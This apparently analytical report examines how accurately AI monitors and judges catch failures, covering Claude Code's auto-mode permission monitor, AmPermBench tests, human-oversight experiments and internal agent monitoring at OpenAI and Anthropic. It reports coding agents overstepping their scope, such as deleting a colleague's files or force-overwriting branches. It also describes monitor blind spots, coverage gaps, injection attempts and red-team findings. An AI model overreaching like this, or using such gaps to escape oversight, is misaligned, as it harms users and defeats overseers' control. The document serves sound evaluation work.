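Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen, while Chen, Lu and colleagues prefer PPI++. Their results are compatible because the two groups make different assumptions about where the labels come from. Chen, Lu and colleagues assume that people label a random sample of the items being judged. Lee and colleagues allow the calibration set to have a different base rate from those items, as long as the evaluator's error rates are the same on both.

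Calibration sets often do have a different base rate, because people collect extra flawed examples to measure recall. Suppose a team labels 500 flawed and 500 sound items, on which the monitor has its usual error rates, and applies each method without adjustment to a stream of a million items with a base rate of 0.5%:

| Method | Main assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | Recall and the false alarm rate match those in the stream | 0.5% |
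| PPI | The labelled items are a random sample of the stream | 20.8% |
| PPI++ | The labelled items are a random sample of the stream | About 30% |
| Constrained maximum likelihood | The base rate and both error rates match those in the stream | About 1.3% |

Only Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer, but its confidence interval runs from −1.8% to 1.6% because five false alarms among 500 sound items are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. The constrained method comes fairly close because its limits keep the error rates from moving far enough to fit the misleading base rate.

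Chen, Lu and colleagues leave changes in the base rate to future work, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method can have a higher variance. That variance can make the estimate useless. When Chen, Lu and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, they had only 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, compared with 27 to 30 for PPI++. Lee and colleagues' intervals on other data from the same site were 18 to 27 points wide, so the small number of labels and the weak judges were probably part of the reason the Rogan–Gladen intervals were so wide.

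The choice is also less stark if the team knows how it selected the labelled items. Chen, Lu and colleagues sketch a version of their estimator that weights each label by the inverse of its chance of selection, which would let a team oversample flagged items without distorting the result. The weighting doesn't help with planted flaws or examples from an old benchmark, since they were never part of the stream.

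Reusing a calibration set is riskier when comparing two models, because the judge's error rates can depend on whose work it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge two models' reasoning on biology questions. It wrongly rejected 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen 2.5's. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate:

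| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, with labels for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting the result with borrowed error rates made it much worse than leaving it uncorrected. PPI++ was the only method to show clearly that Gemma was ahead, though it overstated the lead. Fiedler also proves that PPI++ reduces to the Rogan–Gladen formula when its labels come from another model and it corrects for the difference in base rates. The efficiency of PPI++ therefore depends on fresh labels for the model being measured.

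A team that updates its agent faces the same risk even if users' requests stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that a new model may write in a different style, which can change the judge's errors. If the example monitor's false alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.5% after an update, the old correction would give a failure rate of 1.3% when the true rate was still 0.5%. If recall instead fell from 60% to 40%, it would give 0.33%. The paper recommends checking the correction against some human labels for each new model, and recalibrating if it is off.

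### Reviewing the flags

When flaws are rare, a team can avoid the false alarm problem by checking a sample of the flags to measure precision. The formula becomes

true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

If reviewers check 300 of the example monitor's 1,295 flags, they will find about 70 real flaws. With a recall of 60%, that gives a true rate of 0.40% to 0.61%, which is about as precise as the estimate from labelling 100,000 sound items. If the recall was measured on 100 flawed items, its uncertainty widens the range only to about 0.39% to 0.65%. The review also shows how often the monitor raises false alarms in the current stream, so there is no need to rely on an old estimate of that rate.

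*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, counts violations that a program can verify and uses an AI judge only for the remaining runs. The judge flags too many of those runs as violations, so the paper reports the verified count as a lower bound, along with an unadjusted total. It treats the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which corrects for the judge's known error rates, as a sensitivity analysis.

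After people review the flags, the main remaining source of error is recall, the share of failures the monitor catches. If a monitor, like the one in the previous section, catches 95% of planted flaws but only 65% of real ones, a correction based on the 95% figure will give a failure rate about a third too low, however carefully people review the flags. If the monitor flags nothing, as a quality gate described in *Catching One in Five* (2026) did, there is nothing to review or correct.

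## How have deployed evaluators done when someone checked them?

The results depend on how the tester found the flawed items. In tests of Claude Code's auto mode alone, the miss rate ranged from about 6% to 81%. The highest rates came from tasks in which the user hadn't said what the agent was allowed to touch, so the monitor lacked the information it needed. In another company's ordering agent, an AI judge noted many apparent problems, but the gate that decided whether a conversation had failed didn't use those notes.

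### How auto mode decides

Auto mode lets an AI monitor approve a coding agent's actions in place of the user. It is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Many actions never reach the monitor. The agent can read and search files without a check, and it can edit files inside the project folder, where version control lets the user review the changes. The monitor judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

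The monitor has two stages: a quick filter that outputs only yes or no, and a slower check that reads the same input but reasons before deciding. The prompt has more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as mass deletion or sending data to an unknown service. It also includes an instruction to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" shouldn't cover deleting a whole batch of them.

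The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's commentary or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the commentary so that an agent couldn't talk the monitor into a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had already agreed. In tests, the monitor did worse on real dangerous actions when it also saw the commentary and tool output. It missed the fewest when it saw only the commands, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

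This design prevents the monitor from checking some facts. For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the monitor can't determine whether the agent looked that number up or invented it.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic published three measurements in early 2026, each before and after the slower check:

| Test set | Items | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
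| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

An agent's action is overeager when it pursues the user's goal by a means the user hadn't authorised. The 17% is about nine misses, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 9% to 30%. The synthetic set gives a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but it covers only one kind of harm, and invented cases are often easier to spot than real ones.

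Under the bell-curve model, the slower check made the monitor both more accurate (d′ rose from about 2.9 to 3.6) and more lenient (the criterion moved from about −0.1 to 0.8). If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the slower check removes about 8,100 false alarms per 100,000 actions and adds about ten misses. This reduces total harm unless a miss does more than about 780 times as much harm as a false alarm. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, that threshold is about 7,800 times.

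In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a rewrite of shared history, but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise a forced overwrite of the branch, and approval of one action doesn't extend to the next similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but the losses outweighed the gains in every version it tried.

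### What a block means

With a miss rate of 17% and a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the precision formula gives the following results for 100,000 actions:

| Harmful actions | Harmful and blocked | Harmful and missed | Harmless but blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |

The small sample of real dangerous actions makes the miss rate uncertain, but this barely affects precision. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision stays between 15% and 18% across the whole interval for the miss rate. The number of misses is far less certain, ranging from 9 to 30 of the 100 harmful actions.

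The number of blocks is weak evidence of how much harm a monitor prevents. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and offers this as evidence that auto mode was useful. But if sessions typically had about 26 checked actions, a monitor that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions would block something in about 10% of sessions even if no agent did anything dangerous. Someone would have to read the blocked commands to find out whether they were dangerous.

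Low precision is less of a problem here than in most monitoring because the agent usually finds another route after being blocked. If the monitor alerted a person each time, five out of six alerts would be false alarms at the higher base rate.

### Are people any better?

In its first account of auto mode, Anthropic called it a substantial improvement for users who had switched off permission prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who read every prompt carefully. Later figures suggest that careful readers are uncommon. Anthropic reports that by August 2026, users were approving 97% of prompts and starting a quarter of interactive sessions with the prompts switched off. But they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work.

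The main evidence is the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for auto mode. Anthropic's counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it allowed. Adding human review to auto mode would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

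Testers also became less watchful as a session went on. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate stayed flat, as one would expect of a model that judges each item in a separate call.

Anthropic makes the product and ran the comparison, and several features of the study could have favoured auto mode. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose. The article doesn't report how many different commands the study used or how often the testers refused harmless ones. If there were only a few dozen commands, the 89% is less certain than 1,053 trials would suggest. The dangerous commands were obvious by design, so the result doesn't extend to subtle ones.

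People did much better in a smaller, independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

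The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with 13.6%. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions and saw only 18 prompts, 39% of which involved overreach. Some of the overreach was harmless enough that a sensible person might allow it. For example, most participants approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that action, they blocked about 68% of the overreach. Still, Yan's result shows that people can catch many bad actions when the prompts are few and clear and problems are common.

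In another of Yan's groups, a model reviewed the 18 actions first and passed ten to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. The participants still approved 46% of the overreach. Auto mode avoids this problem because it blocks flagged actions itself and calls the user only after repeated blocks.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

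This comparison is weak because it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions and 63 of them contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode sessions run longer without interruption, so they may well draw more flags. Users also chose their own mode, and neither figure includes harm the safety systems missed.

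Anthropic also paid for two outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions, and Anthropic then strengthened the monitor. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the monitor caught about half of those it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This suggests that the improvements extended beyond the examples Anthropic was shown.

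A test by the company Trajectory Labs provides much less evidence about the monitor. It tried to redirect an agent with text planted in the material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for the extra protection to prevent.

### When nobody has said what is allowed

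The highest miss rates come from deliberately vague tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests for operations work such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches. Each request has a clear goal but leaves open which objects it covers or how much risk the user would accept.

Auto mode missed 81.0% of the out-of-scope actions, partly because 37% of all the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which its monitor doesn't check. Among the 160 actions the monitor did judge, it blocked 29.7% of the out-of-scope ones and 31.9% of the permitted ones, so its verdicts didn't distinguish the two.

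In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. A reference answer for each task listed the objects the agent was allowed to change, and any action aimed at something else counted as out of scope.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
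|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each monitor judged its own product's agent, so the table isn't a like-for-like comparison of the monitors. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The user didn't mention ownership, but under the reference answer the agent could delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well, and the monitor approved.

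This kind of gap was behind nearly all the errors. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything its tools had returned. The researchers then added one sentence to each request, saying for example that the agent could delete only development files that belonged to Alex and to a particular component. They submitted the same recorded actions to the same monitors again:

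| Product | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% | −0.2 → 3.5 |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% | −0.1 → 2.5–2.7 |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% | −0.3 → 2.9 |

The d′ column is calculated from the reported rates. The starting miss rate for Claude Code differs from the 54% in the previous table because the monitor doesn't always give the same verdict. On three occasions it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

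Other remedies did little on their own. Stronger models from the same companies missed 82 of Codex's 84 out-of-scope actions and 26 of Qwen Code's 35, slightly more than the default models did on a rerun. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because the model refused to answer at the slower check, which the product treats as a block. The switch also raised false alarms from 23 to 134 on 224 permitted actions from another benchmark.

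Yang and colleagues also gave nine models extra facts about each object, such as its owner. Without the rules, a model could be told that a file belonged to a colleague but not that colleagues' files were off limits, so the overall miss rate stayed at about 60%. The extra facts lowered it from 9% to 1% when the models also had the rules.

### Leniency or missing information?

Most of these misses come from missing information. When the rules were stated, the monitors approved out-of-scope actions less often and also blocked permitted ones less often. If leniency had been the main problem, stating the rules would have led them to block more of both. The monitors did approve out-of-scope actions far more often than they blocked permitted ones, which meets the definition of a leniency asymmetry, but so would any evaluator that can't tell the two apart and approves more than half of everything.

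It is still unclear what a monitor should do when it can't tell whether an action is in scope. Of the 360 actions the three agents proposed on these tasks, 143 were out of scope. At that rate, blocking every action would be better than approving every action if a miss did more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a false alarm, which seems likely for deleting a colleague's files. If only 1% of vague requests led to an out-of-scope action in ordinary use, a miss would have to do more than 99 times as much harm for blocking to be better. We can't tell from the benchmark which default is right, because its designers chose how often vague requests lead to out-of-scope actions.

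However, some of Claude Code's approvals were too lenient by Anthropic's own standard. Under its prompt, whatever the agent chose by itself is unauthorised until the user approves it, and a vague request doesn't count as approval. Anthropic had traced most of the misses it examined to the same error of treating a loosely related request as consent.

Codex's monitor was more plainly lenient once the rules were explicit, because it approved some actions that it had correctly rated as poorly authorised. The monitor rates how well the user has authorised an action and, separately, how risky the action is. In one run with the rules stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 approvals, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible,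 limited or small.

Stating the rules helped the agents even more than it helped the monitors. When the three agents redid all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code reached only 49%, partly because it kept attempting writes that the product denied.

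The researchers took their sentences straight from the reference answers, but real users would have to supply such rules themselves. Yan tested whether people write useful rules of a simpler kind. Thirty-five participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put the decision off, and they blocked only 40% of the overreach. The group that had no rules and was asked to approve each action individually blocked more.

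### Why auto mode's miss rates differ so much

| Where the dangerous actions came from | Auto mode's miss rate |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after strengthening | 7% |
| Obvious commands shown to testers | 11% |
| Real actions that someone at Anthropic refused or flagged | 17% |
| Vague operations tasks, as tested by Yang and colleagues | 54% |
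| Vague operations tasks, as tested by Ji and colleagues, checked actions only | 70% |

Chance can't explain the gap between Anthropic's 17% and the 54% that Yang and colleagues measured. Their figure comes from only 24 actions, but its 95% interval runs from about 35% to 72%, entirely above Anthropic's 9% to 30%. Anthropic had also moved the monitor to a newer model by the time of the independent test, so an older, weaker version doesn't explain the gap either.

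How each group chose its examples matters more. Somebody had noticed each of Anthropic's 52 real cases, whereas AmPermBench counts an action as wrong if it conflicts with the reference answer, whether or not anyone in the situation could have known it was wrong. Ji and colleagues themselves attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to the workload and see no contradiction between the two results.

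The harmless actions differ just as much. Anthropic's 0.4% comes from ordinary work, most of which is plainly safe. On the benchmark, Claude Code's monitor blocked 37% of permitted actions, which were deletions, restarts and cancellations that happened to stay within an unstated limit. The 37% would therefore be a misleading estimate of how often auto mode interrupts a normal session, and the 0.4% would be just as misleading for a day of clearing out shared servers.

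None of these figures is the miss rate in deployment. To measure that, someone would need to take a random sample of the actions that auto mode approved and ask the users what they had meant to allow.

### A gate with no connection to its judge

An evaluator can also detect a flaw and still have no effect. *Catching One in Five* describes an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI judge scored each test conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. The judge could also note suspected bugs. A separate gate then passed or failed the conversation.

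In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, but people who read them confirmed 23 defects. Some defects in this agent could cost a customer money, such as a phantom item in the cart or an order placed without clear confirmation.

The judge's notes and scores had no effect on the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule in the code. Across a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and the gate still passed every conversation. Of those notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or with confirming an order. The judge had no category for such problems, so it filed 113 of them under "brand voice".

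The paper concludes that the judge mostly perceived the defects and that the company's system lost them. The data support the second claim better than the first. The judge wrote a bug note for 57% of conversations. Two people independently labelled a sample of 80 conversations and found defects in 15 and 9 of them, for a combined total of 16 (20%). If that sample is typical, at most about a third of the judge's notes could have matched a defect that either person saw. Connecting the notes to the gate would then have failed more than half of all conversations, many of them wrongly. There may also be defects that neither person found, since each missed at least one that the other caught.

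The evidence also covers only one company's agent and one brand. A program generated the conversations, with extra weight on difficult situations, and a single analyst confirmed the 23 defects. Even so, the gate caught none of the 23, so its recall on defects like these is unlikely to be above about 14%. Testing the judge alone would not have revealed the problem, which lay in how the judge was connected to the rest of the system.

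### Monitoring inside OpenAI and Anthropic

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. The monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each session, including the agent's private reasoning, within 30 minutes of the session's end and sends suspicious cases to people.

In five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered an alert of moderate severity, many of them deliberate tests by staff, and no real session triggered the highest level. That is five moderate alerts per 100,000 sessions if there were 20 million sessions, or two if there were 50 million. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, which is at least 20 times as often. This doesn't mean Anthropic's agents misbehave more, because alert rates depend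 on the threshold as much as on the agents.

The monitor flagged every session that employees reported separately. How much this proves depends first on the number of reports, which the article doesn't give. If there were five, the monitor could still miss as many as 45% of such cases. That upper limit would fall to 14% with 20 reports and 3% with 100.

Perfect agreement with employee reports can also hide a high miss rate on failures that employees don't notice. Suppose there were 100 conspicuous failures and 100 subtle ones. The monitor catches all the conspicuous failures and 30 of the subtle ones, while employees report 20 of the conspicuous failures and none of the subtle ones. The monitor has then flagged every failure that employees reported, but it has missed 70 of the 200 failures, or 35%. OpenAI said it couldn't yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended real traffic.

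A monitor also misses failures in traffic it doesn't cover. OpenAI said in March that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic went unmonitored. Later, an outside researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and another from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent three weeks at the company with access to its code. They estimated that the monitoring system in place up to 21 July covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The two estimates may not count the same traffic, since OpenAI's was for coding agents and the later one was for agents in general. If failures are equally common in monitored and unmonitored sessions, a monitor that catches 90% of the failures in the traffic it covers would catch between 68% and 85% of all failures at the researchers'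 estimated coverage.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports several new vulnerabilities in those systems. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't verified the fixes.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own account of the risks from misaligned models, but it did not test the monitors. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report from August 2026. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.
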